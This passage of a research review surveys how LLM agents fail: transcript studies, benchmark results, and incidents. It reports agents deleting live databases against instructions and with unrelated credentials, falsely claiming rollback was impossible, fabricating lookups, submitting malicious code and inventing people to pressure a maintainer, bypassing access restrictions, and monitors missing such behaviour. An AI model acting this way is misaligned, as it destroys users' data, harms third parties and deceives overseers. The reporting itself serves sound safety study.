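In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) asked an agent to design an image-recognition neural network under an unusual constraint. Over about ten weeks, without interference from outsiders, the agent proposed around 100 changes, wrote the code, ran the experiments and interpreted the results.

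The first brief let the agent propose any change. On the first test set, it raised the network's accuracy from 69.7% to 95.1%, mostly through the first change it adopted. After that, it mainly made small adjustments to settings, and only two of its first 42 proposals changed the code. Six of the last 29 of those 42 proposals succeeded, adding an average of 0.17 percentage points each.

Safdar and Saadeldin then required the agent to cite a published result for each idea or label it as its own extrapolation. Of the next 21 proposals they classified, 16 changed the code. They credit the rule with noticeably changing what the agent proposed, but they also gave the agent access to research papers and permission to make code-level changes at the same time, so the effect of the rule alone is unknown. The success rate was 38%, compared with 36% before, so the bolder proposals were not clearly better,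 though improvement may have been harder by then. Accuracy reached 96.6%.

Much of the agent's caution came from the procedure it had to follow. It tested one change at a time, kept the change if accuracy improved, and otherwise reversed it. This ruled out any idea that needed two changes to improve accuracy. But the agent also went back to small changes after an ambitious one failed, even when the rules allowed another attempt. Late in the project, it wrote in its notes that a fundamentally different approach was needed, then proposed another variation on the current design.

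Accurate records could also mislead the agent. It reused settings from the first set of images on a harder set, where some of the settings that had helped before made results worse. It reconsidered them only after a person told it to tune the network again. Safdar and Saadeldin recommend recording the conditions under which each finding held, so that the agent can retest it when those conditions change.

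### Interventions, comparisons and odd episodes

The result of a live trial depends on both the agent and the people who help it. If Andon Labs had let agents complete purchases, the $5 MacBooks might have led to a real loss. Safdar and Saadeldin list every human intervention, from the first brief to the decision to stop, which makes the helpers' part easier to judge. The shop and café reports give examples of interventions but no complete count, so readers can't work out how often an agent would have failed without help.

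Customers can also distort the results. Andon Labs says that people at every one of its sites tried to trick the agents several times on most days. An ordinary shop would face less of this, so the losses may exaggerate how badly an agent would do there. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who had agreed to test Anthropic's set-up, got the agent to give away its entire stock. Their test showed that determined customers could manipulate the agent, but it provides little evidence of how the agent would serve ordinary ones.

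Most trials also follow only one copy of each agent, whose early experiences shape what it does later. In the AI Village, Gemini 2.5 Pro saved notes about repeated software faults to its memory and began to treat its own misplaced clicks as further faults. The Village had no second copy for comparison, so, as Tekofsky points out, nobody knows whether a fresh one would have developed the same habit. The Stockholm café also has no human-managed counterpart to show whether a café in that location could be profitable.

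Odd episodes, such as the promised delivery in a blue blazer, get more attention and are easier to remember than weeks of routine restocking, and retelling them can bring a company publicity. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the San Francisco shop beyond marketing Andon Labs.

Tekofsky's team searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases, or about one in 1,700, in which an agent stated an intention to make something up and then did so. That count misses false claims made without a stated intention, which were common in the promotional emails.

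Shapira and colleagues showed that an agent can erase its owner's email set-up and report success. One clear case is enough to prove this, and they published logs that let others follow how it happened. They did not try to estimate how often failures happen.

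## What transcripts of failed runs show

In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent, which had administrator rights in the company chat, opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of searching the directory for Alex. It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name.

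The run comes from *TheAgentCompany* (2024), a benchmark of office tasks. The paper describes such a case as a fake "shortcut" and says the agent renamed another user. Wang and colleagues, who use the run as their main example, say instead that the agent renamed the account it was logged in with. Only two of the agent's 98 actions, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent. The transcript contained evidence of the mistake in two places, but the agent never checked.

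### Reading a run from start to finish

A benchmark score shows only that a run failed, so researchers read the whole transcript to find out why. They look for the step where a plan or belief first went wrong, trace the later steps that relied on it, and note anything that contradicted it. In *AgentRx* (2026), for example, three annotators marked every failure in a run, including those the agent recovered from, and then identified the earliest one it never recovered from.

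Studies differ in which step of a failed run they look for. Wang and colleagues recorded the earliest error whose consequences reached the final failure. For 88 runs, they could compare this step with the one that human annotators had previously labelled as decisive. Their step was the same in 40 runs, earlier in 37 and later in 11. When it was earlier, this was usually because the plan already contained a wrong assumption, and the agent only acted on it in the step the annotators had labelled.

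### Ninety-five failed runs

Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Most runs were attempts to answer difficult research questions, and a few were programming tasks. Of the 95 errors, 40 were bad decisions made with adequate information. Another 25 were fabrications, such as an agent reporting a lookup it had never performed, and 10 came from misreading or dropping an observation.

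In the question-answering runs, agents made the error a median of 18% of the way through. The final output came a median of 67% of the run later, so agents typically spent most of the run working from a mistake.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the transcript contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. In 32 of those 68, the evidence was already there when the agent made the error. In 60 of the 68 (88%), no agent acted on the evidence. In 41 of these 60 runs, an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it, and in the other 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent, whose job was to verify a list of gyms, noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

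In 29 runs (31%), an agent or tool flagged a problem. The agent usually responded by retrying or making a new plan, which changed its next action but not the false belief behind it, so the same problem returned in another form. Four responses removed part of the error, and none removed all of it. The method almost guarantees the absence of full corrections, because a fully corrected error could not have caused the final failure and would not have been recorded as its cause.

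By the study's estimate, returning an agent to a saved state from just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping was faulty, and the agent would have followed it again after returning to the saved state. A separate judge that read the neglected evidence could have caught the error in 70 runs, and a fixed statement of the task and its limits could have done so in 64. These estimates are judgments from reading transcripts, since nobody re-ran the agents with the extra checks in place.

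Some failures had causes outside the agents. Magentic-One, one of the six systems, has a lead agent that directs the others. In 26 of its 58 runs in the source collection, the model provider's content filter blocked a request from the lead agent and ended the work. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The collection's human annotators blamed an agent other than the lead for 21 of the 25. A simple text search found these crashes, so identifying them did not require interpreting the transcripts.

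### How far to trust these figures

Claude, an AI model, annotated the transcripts, with a separate instance reading each one. It had to cite particular steps for its claims so that others could check them, but Wang and colleagues did not have people annotate a sample for comparison.

Models are often bad at finding the first mistake in a run. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people mark it in 2,518 runs, then tested whether six leading models could find it (*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*). The best model found it in 26.8% of the software runs and 32.3% of the command-line runs. *TrajAudit* (2026), an automated diagnosis system, was least accurate on errors in the first fifth of a run. When it chose the wrong step, the step was too late 81% of the time. Wang and colleagues' annotator does not seem to share that bias, since it usually placed the error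 earlier than people did when they disagreed. Their claim that errors enter early is therefore harder to verify and needs support from studies with human labels.

The two collections of runs date from 2025, so their agents are well behind those of late 2026. The agents also worked in isolated test environments and, unlike the agent that renamed an account in the simulated company, none of them changed an outside system.

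The most important limitation is that the sample includes only failed runs. If agents ignore contrary evidence just as often in successful runs, the 88% figure doesn't help explain why runs fail.

### Early errors and late symptoms

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) also examined successful runs. Its 1,794 transcripts, 610 successful and 1,184 failed, came from coding agents working on 89 command-line tasks with seven models and three harnesses. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, then two people reviewed each failed transcript in full and settled the final labels.

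The median failed run lasted 27 steps. Half of the failed runs had reached the decisive error by step 7, and half were past the point of recovery by about step 12. The first visible sign of trouble typically came around step 16.

In one run, the agent tried to enter a repository's folder at step 2. The command failed without an error message, so the agent assumed it had worked and built a whole website in the wrong folder. The problem surfaced only at step 23, when the version-control program Git reported that the folder was not a repository.

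The median time available for repair was a single step, though 239 runs remained recoverable for more than ten. In the three-state recovery model, many of these errors had a high b, which favours preventing them over repairing them. But the label "unrecoverable" relies on hindsight, since it means that the agent did not recover, and another attempt from the same point might have.

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimates the chance of success from different points in 47 coding runs by continuing each run many times from those points. The decisive step came a median of 28% of the way through the run, and the point of no return came a median of six steps later. This is good evidence that failures often begin early, because the method does not depend on a reader's judgment of which step mattered.

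Zhao and colleagues found that agents corrected at least one error in 71% of successful runs, and a successful repair took a median of five steps. Visible error signals were about equally common in successful runs (74%) and failed ones (72%). But in 92% of successful runs, agents responded to at least one signal while recovery was still possible, compared with 37% of failed runs.

This comparison supports the view that ignored evidence contributes to failure, but it exaggerates the difference between successful and failed runs. A successful run never passes a point of no return, so the agent can respond to a signal at any time. In many failed runs, the first signal came after that point, when even a sensible response would not have counted.

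Whether an agent recovers also depends on the feedback it gets. In Rahman and colleagues' runs, agents solved the task after a first mistake 30.5% of the time, and in 38.5% of runs they never detected the mistake. Agents repairing software often failed to notice their errors but recovered because feedback from the environment exposed the problem. On command-line tasks, agents noticed more of their errors but had less feedback and often stayed stuck.

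Successful runs can also contain serious errors. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark scored the run as solved, so a study of failed runs would not have included it.

An automated monitor might catch errors as they happen, but the one Zhao and colleagues tested missed most failures. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read unfinished transcripts and judge whether the run could still be saved. Its alarms were correct 82% of the time, but it detected only 18.2% of lost runs when given just the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the main requirements. Without the requirements, a monitor can't detect that an agent has neglected one. It flagged fewer than 9% of failures while the run could still be saved.

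### Where longer tasks break

These transcripts show when a run goes wrong but not whether longer tasks fail in different ways. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* by lengthening tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms. They either added necessary steps to a task or joined several tasks together. They then ran GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on the lengthened tasks, producing more than 3,100 transcripts.

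As tasks got longer, success held steady or fell gradually at first, then dropped sharply, at a different point in each domain. Success on web tasks collapsed when they were made only slightly longer, while operating-system and database tasks could be lengthened more before success dropped. Success fell fastest on the robot tasks. Across four increasing lengths, the GPT-5 models' success rate went from 93% to 41%, 26% and 7%, and Claude's from 96% to 26%, 11% and 4%.

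In the robot tasks, the model wrote a complete plan before the simulator carried it out, so the model never saw the result of one movement before choosing the next. A steep decline is to be expected because the model had no chance to recover from mistakes. The researchers built the web and operating-system tasks from ones that GPT-5-mini had solved perfectly in a baseline run. Some of those successes were probably lucky, which would make the first drop larger than the added length alone would cause.

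To explain the failures, Wang, Bai and colleagues sorted them into seven categories, which can overlap:

| Category | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Environment | Something changes or fails, and the agent does not register it |
| Instruction | The request is unclear, or the agent follows only part of it |
| False assumption | The agent treats a guess as fact |
| Planning error | The agent chooses the wrong steps or the wrong order |
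| Catastrophic forgetting | The agent stops applying an earlier instruction or fact |
| History error accumulation | Later steps build on an uncorrected mistake |
| Memory limitation | Needed information no longer fits in the context window |

They argue that planning and memory failures come to dominate as tasks get longer, and that better models alone will not fix this. Their chart of failure types compares domains, not task lengths, so it does not demonstrate the shift. The categories are also hard to apply consistently. Two experts who labelled the same 40 transcripts reached an agreement score of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The AI judge that labelled the full set scored 0.84 against one human annotator, which shows that it could largely reproduce that person's labels but does not show that those labels were correct.

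It is still useful to distinguish forgetting from memory limits, because they need different remedies. A larger context window can help when a rule has dropped out of the text, but not when the agent still has the rule in its context and no longer applies it. In one web task, an agent had to report the total of a cancelled order. It found the total, $365.42, and said it would report it after visiting the video games page, but it kept navigating until it reached the 60-step limit.

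### Information the agents already had

Zhao and colleagues attribute 57.9% of decisive errors to misuse of available information, compared with 32.8% to a lack of knowledge or skill. The detailed causes give a more complicated picture:

| Cause of the decisive error | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Acting on an unchecked assumption | 30.7% |
| Lacking knowledge of a tool or subject | 24.0% |
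| Ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| Carrying out a reasonable approach incorrectly | 8.8% |
| An obstacle in the environment | 8.8% |
| Misreading a command's output | 4.4% |
| Continuing despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| Acting before basic checks | 3.7% |
| Other | 0.6% |

The agent's first mistake was more often to assume something it could have checked than to ignore contrary evidence, which was rarely how a failure began. The evidence it later ignored contradicted that assumption. One agent saw a message that `sudo`, a program that runs commands with administrator rights, was not installed. It concluded that it lacked permission to create a folder in the required place and built everything somewhere else.

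Experiments confirm that agents use evidence, but unreliably. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) took 43 cases in which an agent had to consult records before acting, and made one decisive record unavailable. Three agents acted 37 to 45 percentage points less often without the record, but still acted in about half of the cases. In nearly all of those cases, they had called the tool that should have supplied the record, although that does not prove they noticed it was missing.

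Other agents found useful evidence but did not act on it. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes an agent that was trying to identify a chemical compound. It retrieved a list of 20 candidates that included the right one, then guessed without consulting the list. Another agent noticed that its proposed structure did not match the measurements and submitted it anyway. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) reports that agents investigating a problem usually encountered the evidence that would settle it but often failed to act on that evidence.

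One possible cause is that agents assume an action has worked before they see the result. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) examined 100 cases in which agents in a simulated household had overlooked a new observation, probing what each agent believed before acting, after acting and after seeing the result. The agents formed a strong false belief as soon as they acted, and seeing the result barely weakened it. The study selected only cases where agents had overlooked an observation, so it can't show how common this is, but the pattern fits the agent that messaged the wrong person and went on believing it had asked Alex.

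Giving an agent more records will not prevent many of these failures, because the agent also has to consult the right record before it acts and change its plan if the record contradicts it. A harness can enforce part of this, for example by blocking the agent from storing a claim without a source or by checking that a folder exists before the agent writes to it. Prompts can help too, as Anthropic found with the price checks in its shop. Such checks still depend on correct records, and they would do little to prevent the one-third of coding failures that came from a lack of knowledge or skill.

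## Incidents and reports from users and companies

Most of the failed runs in the transcript studies took place in isolated test environments, where a wrong command did no real damage. Since 2025, agents have also damaged live systems or acted on them without permission, and the people involved have published accounts. These accounts seem to share a pattern: an agent meets an obstacle and gets around it in a way that nobody had prohibited, which it can do because it has more access than its task requires. Four cases, from July 2025 to October 2026, fit this pattern to different degrees.

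### A database deleted during a code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software entrepreneurs called SaaStr, was trying out a Replit agent that builds software from descriptions in ordinary language. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). The project was also under a freeze meant to prevent any change to live systems. The agent had apparently run into only a trivial obstacle, some database queries that came back empty, and later wrote that it had panicked. That explanation deserves little weight, because a model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible account whether or not it matches what caused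 the action.

The agent then told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version of the database would not work. Lemkin tried anyway and recovered the data. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation said the rollback feature could undo database changes. If Lemkin had kept believing the false answer, it could have done more lasting harm than the deletion.

The freeze was only an instruction, and nothing in the software stopped an agent working on a program in development from changing the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said this should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, so an agent that ignores a freeze can delete only a test copy. It also improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan.

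### A storage volume deleted in nine seconds

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, describes how a coding agent deleted the company's live database and backups in April 2026. PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent, made by Cursor and running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a staging environment, which is a copy of a system for testing changes.

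The agent found that some login credentials did not match and decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. It used a token, which works like a password, that it had found in a file unrelated to its task. The token was meant for managing web domains. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* reports that PocketOS hadn't realised the token would also permit deletions.

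The deletion caused a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. PocketOS began rebuilding its records by hand, though The Verge reports that the data was eventually recovered.

Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Railway let a single command erase a volume without confirmation, kept backups on the same volume as the live data, and issued tokens with broad permissions. Fixing any one of these would have limited the damage, whatever the agent's reason for deleting the volume. A person watching the screen would have had little chance to read the command and stop it within nine seconds.

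The agent apparently had written rules as well. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* says that when Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the safety rules it had broken. The Verge advises caution about details that come from the chatbot. But Crane could check the agent's instructions to see whether the rules existed, though that would not verify the agent's account of its motives.

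### A security test that reached real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests what advanced models could do in a cyberattack. In July 2026 it asked agents to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

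In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it look impossible to solve within the rules. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break the rules. That can't be the whole explanation, because the agent also broke them in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

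AISI had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' full ability. It had not instructed the agents to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July. Staff then stopped all the runs within an hour.

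In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested at AISI whether a clear instruction would have been enough to prevent the attack. They replayed the worst run with simulated tools, starting just before the attack, and added evidence to the summary of the agent's earlier work that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With enough of this evidence, Mythos 5 usually said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when they had it resume the task instead, it attacked in every replay, even with 16 such additions.

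The researchers then added a section telling the agent not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. This prohibition was far more effective than the facts that should have made it unnecessary. It might work better in the user's instructions, where such a rule would normally appear, than in a summary of past work.

Mythos 5 often justified its actions by concluding that its targets were simulated, even though its evidence was equally consistent with a real person. Its behavior resembles that of the coding agents that had the relevant facts in their transcripts but did not act on them. Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question, since only three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions when the researchers simply asked whether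 the maintainer was real. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, but its reasoning more often mentioned that it might be in a test, so it may not behave as well in ordinary use.

### Real forms on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) gives examples of several kinds of less serious behaviour. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, ran commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw, reached data behind an access restriction, and worked around the limits of its own tool for reading web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact.

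The company withheld the names of the organisations and many details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so the task and obstacle are not clear in every case. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) describes one example, in which agents were supposed to use practice pages but sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department after the pages failed to load. If this account is right, the exercise lacked a simple limit to keep the agents from reaching the real form.

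Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. This protects outsiders from the tests, but a company can't do the same if its agents need the web to book travel or file forms.

### How well the cases fit the pattern

| Case | Obstacle | Had anyone ruled the route out? | Access beyond the task |
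|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Empty query results, by the agent's own account | Yes, with a code freeze and an instruction to ask first | The live database, during development work |
| PocketOS | Credentials that did not match | Apparently, since the agent listed safety rules it had broken | A token that could delete live storage |
| AISI's test | A hard task, which a faulty prompt sometimes made look impossible | Not in the instructions | The open internet, provided for downloading tools |
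| Anthropic's report | Access restrictions, tool limits and, reportedly, practice pages that did not load | In part, since some actions got around existing restrictions | Live websites |

AISI's test is the only one of these cases in which clearly nobody had ruled out the agent's route. Lemkin had explicitly forbidden changes, and charging a fee for data makes it fairly clear that a website's owner doesn't want it taken without paying. Since agents sometimes do harmful things that people have forbidden, longer instructions alone won't solve the problem. AISI's replays suggest that instructions help a great deal but still leave a risk, which may be too high when one command can shut a company down for a day.

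In most of the cases, the agent met an obstacle before it took the harmful action. This is weak evidence that obstacles make overstepping more likely, because the coding agents in the transcript studies also ran into errors in most of their successful runs. To test the link, researchers would have to compare how often agents overstep with and without an obstacle. In some AISI runs, agents misbehaved even though they had a legitimate way to finish, which suggests that a task doesn't have to be impossible for an agent to overstep.

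In all four cases the agent had more access than it needed, but this pattern partly reflects which incidents get reported. An agent that tries to delete a database without the necessary permission gets an error message, and the attempt doesn't make the news. The cases therefore don't show that broad access makes agents more inclined to overstep. Access does determine how much damage an agent can do when it oversteps, which is a good enough reason to restrict it.

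### What users complain about

Incidents that reach the news are a poor guide to ordinary use. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) looked for more typical problems in 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026, taken from eight forums about AI agents, coding tools and language models. A language model identified 4,367 posts that described at least one failure and sorted the 6,623 failures in them into 23 types.

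The study counted only failures in how an agent carried out its work. An agent that couldn't fix a bug did not count, but one that falsely reported a fix did. The 23 types fall into seven groups:

| Group | Share of reported failures | Typical complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | The agent keeps running without making progress |
| Following instructions and plans | 26.8% | The agent agrees a plan with the user, then does something else |
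| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | The agent reports a change it never made |
| Limits of authority | 15.7% | The agent changes things outside the task |
| Social norms | 6.8% | The agent sounds certain when it is wrong |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | The agent reveals customers' names |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | The agent passes a test by skipping it |

Many of these complaints are about work that the agent finished. One user wanted advice on a document, and the agent began rewriting it. Another asked for a narrow fix to a program, but the agent made much wider changes, so the user discarded everything and redid the fix by hand. A benchmark that checked only whether the fix worked would have missed the problem. Mittal and colleagues also cite research by Pochampally and colleagues, which found that users often felt regret after an agent exceeded its authority, even when they rated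 the result a success.

Only 13% of the failures resembled those at Replit and PocketOS, where an agent acted outside the task, took a serious step without asking or bypassed a security control. The most common complaint, at 15.4%, was about agents that kept running without making progress. Agents asking for permission too often accounted for 1.2%, although people may not bother to post about something so minor.

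Over the 18 months, failures to follow instructions and plans dropped from 31% of the monthly total to 21%, while the share of complaints about stopping and resources rose. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models got better at following instructions, so users gave them larger tasks, where more could be wasted. Because these figures are shares of a total, a fall in one group raises the shares of the others even if those problems are no more frequent than before.

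### What 73 users had experienced

In July and August 2026, the researchers also surveyed 73 people who used agents often, nearly half of them software engineers. Each participant read short scenarios illustrating five of the 23 types and said whether they had experienced anything similar. In 187 of the 365 answers, participants said they had.

Participants expected the failures they considered most serious to be the hardest to notice. For example, bypassing a security control may leave no trace in the agent's reply, where excessive flattery would be visible. This is a problem for any supervision that relies on users to spot failures.

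People who had experienced a type of failure rated it as less serious than people who had not, and were more willing to delegate again. They may have learned how to deal with it. But the survey recruited frequent users, so it would have missed anyone who gave up on agents after a bad experience.

Experience also affected the remedies people chose. Among those who had lived through a failure, the most common long-term response was to change the agent's instructions, which made up 36% of their remedies. Those who had only imagined the failure were more likely to suggest restricting the agent's permissions. The Replit and PocketOS cases support restricting permissions for actions that can't be undone. Experienced users may prefer changing instructions because it is quicker and doesn't block the agent when it needs broad access.

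### Why reports don't give a failure rate

Lemkin's posts show that an agent can delete a live database during a freeze and roughly how it happened, but not how many other agents respected a freeze that week. The failures in *Agents of Chaos* and almost all incident reports have the same limitation, because people rarely write about an agent that did what they asked.

The Reddit study has a large sample but the same difficulty. Failures appear in 2.7% of its posts, but this is not a failure rate per task, because a post may describe months of work or none at all. Mittal and colleagues say they used the posts to find types of failure, not to measure how common each one is. Their survey supports this caution. The ranking of failures by number of Reddit reports had almost no relation to the ranking by how many participants had experienced them (a correlation of 0.03, where 1 would be perfect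 agreement). Over-positivity towards the user, such as flattery, made up only 1.3% of the reports, but 13 of the 16 participants asked about it had encountered it.

The survey's ranking is rough because only 14 to 17 people judged each type of failure, which alone would weaken any correlation. The survey also recorded whether people had ever experienced a failure, not how often. Participants' memories are no better a guide. Before seeing any scenarios, they had to describe a failure they had experienced, but only about half gave a specific example, and none mentioned flattery.

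Users can report only the failures they notice, and the model that the researchers used to sort the posts missed some of those. On a test set of 95 posts, the model was right about 95% of the time when it identified a failure, but it missed about a third of the failures. Most of those posts were ones it had already flagged, so it may have missed a larger share in the full collection.

Individual records can be wrong too. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, describes the loss as permanent, although Lemkin recovered the data. Early reports on PocketOS also appeared before the outcome was known. Harm totals based on such databases will therefore include some losses that were later reversed.

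Organisations that keep complete logs can calculate incident rates, because they know how many runs there were. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives a figure of nine out of 43 runs for Mythos 5. This rate doesn't apply elsewhere, because the filters were off and some of the prompts were faulty. The runs also weren't fully independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so a single run may have made others more likely to go wrong.

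A much larger search followed a separate set of incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but that a configuration error had connected them to the internet. AISI, by contrast, had opened the connection on purpose.

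Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It later found a fourth in some runs with internet access that it had overlooked. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The count of four in 481 million offers limited reassurance, because more than 98% of those transcripts showed no sign that the agent could have reached an outside system. The count also depends on the reviewer. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitoring would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the company's own incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified.

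## Experiments on the data agents work from

To study how bad data affects an agent, researchers can change one record or one tool's answer, keep the rest of the task the same, and compare the two runs. Incident reports are a poor substitute because nobody can rerun the incident with correct records to see whether the agent would have behaved differently. Much of the experimental work concerns silent data faults, which are wrong, out-of-date, contradictory or missing data that reach the agent without an error message. These faults are harder to notice than a timeout because last year's price, for example, looks like any other price.

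### Changing a single answer

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) describes a program that runs an agent on a task and records every result its tools return. The program then repeats the task with the recorded results, but replaces one with a faulty version. Since the task and tools stay the same, any difference in the agent's behaviour probably comes from the fault.

The test has 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 faults. In a third of them, a tool fails visibly, for example by timing out or returning a permission error. In another third, the tool returns bad data without an error: an old value, figures that conflict with another source, an answer to a different question, or nothing. The rest are attacks, such as instructions hidden in a tool's output. An agent passes if it handles the fault properly, whether or not it finishes the task. For example, it might say that a figure may be out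 of date.

| Agent's model | Visible tool failures (of 40) | Silent data faults (of 40) | Attacks (of 40) | Total (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39 | 29 | 37 | 105 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, in each of two harnesses | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 15 | 35 | 89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26 | 13 | 38 | 77 |

All five agents did worst on silent data faults. Together they passed 92% of both the visible-failure scenarios and the attacks, but only 48% of the silent faults. Llama and GPT-4.1 mini each handled an empty result correctly in only one scenario out of ten. They should have treated it as missing data, but an agent can easily take it as proof that there is nothing to find.

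One task asked for the most recent figure for India's population. The tool's true answer was about 1.43 billion, for 2024, and the program replaced it with 1.21 billion, from the 2011 census. The replacement still included the year, but Llama and both Gemini agents reported the 2011 figure as current. DeepSeek pointed out that it was old and added a United Nations estimate for 2024, and GPT-4.1 mini also gave the 2024 figure.

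Apart from DeepSeek V4 Pro, these models were small or old by the time of the study, so newer agents may do better. The comparison between types of fault is also uncertain, because Mazumder and Lia wrote all the scenarios with silent data faults but adapted most of the visible failures from an earlier benchmark. The silent faults may simply have been harder. They describe their findings as a hypothesis.

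### When the agent has to finish the job

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured whether agents could still complete tasks with faulty input. The researchers searched records of real conversations between users and agents for common problems, such as contradictory requests and incomplete tool results. They then had a language model add similar problems to existing benchmarks. They tuned its instructions to lower the performance of one strong model, OpenAI's o3, as much as possible while keeping every task solvable. They used the same instructions to test 24 models, with four attempts per task.

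Accuracy fell by 20.8% on average when users were confusing or tools returned faulty results, and faulty results lowered it more. On a customer-service benchmark, GPT-5.2 succeeded 81% of the time with clean input, 72% with confusing users and 61% with faulty tools. Wang, Chen and colleagues suggest that a model can often use general knowledge to work out what a muddled request means, but not what a missing record contained.

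For most models, faults did the most damage in the middle of a run, possibly because an agent is still cautious at the start and has few choices left near the end. Models that reason at length before acting were no better protected. They often treated the faulty information as important and built a logical-looking argument around it.

The size of the drop is a poor guide to ordinary conditions, because the researchers designed the faults to do harm. Failed tool calls were the most damaging kind of tool fault here, which seems to conflict with AgentCheck, where agents handled them well. But the two studies score different things. An agent that reports a timeout and stops passes AgentCheck's test without completing the job. Its user at least knows that the work is unfinished, while a user who gets India's 2011 population may never find out that the figure is out of date.

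### What an old price costs

*SARC-DQ* (Besanson, 2026) measured how much money silent faults cost. An agent had to decide how much stock to order, and the best quantity depended on the unit price. Besanson gave the agent a faulty price and compared the cost of its order with the cost of the order it placed when it saw the true price, assuming the same customer demand. A fault counted as harmful if it raised the cost by at least 0.5% of what the best possible order would have cost.

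Most of the analysis concerns faults that show only in a record's metadata, such as its date, source or version. For example, a price that is 120 days old is still a valid number, and the agent saw it without the metadata. Claude Haiku 4.5 placed a harmful order in 60% of these cases, and Claude Fable 5, which costs about 15 times as much to run, did so in 62%. The two models priced between them did no better, and none of the four ever warned of a problem with the data.

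No model can tell that a number is 120 days old from the number alone, so this result tells us less about the models than it first appears to. Companies whose software strips the date from a record before passing it to an agent can't solve the problem by paying for a better model.

### Correct data that agents misunderstood

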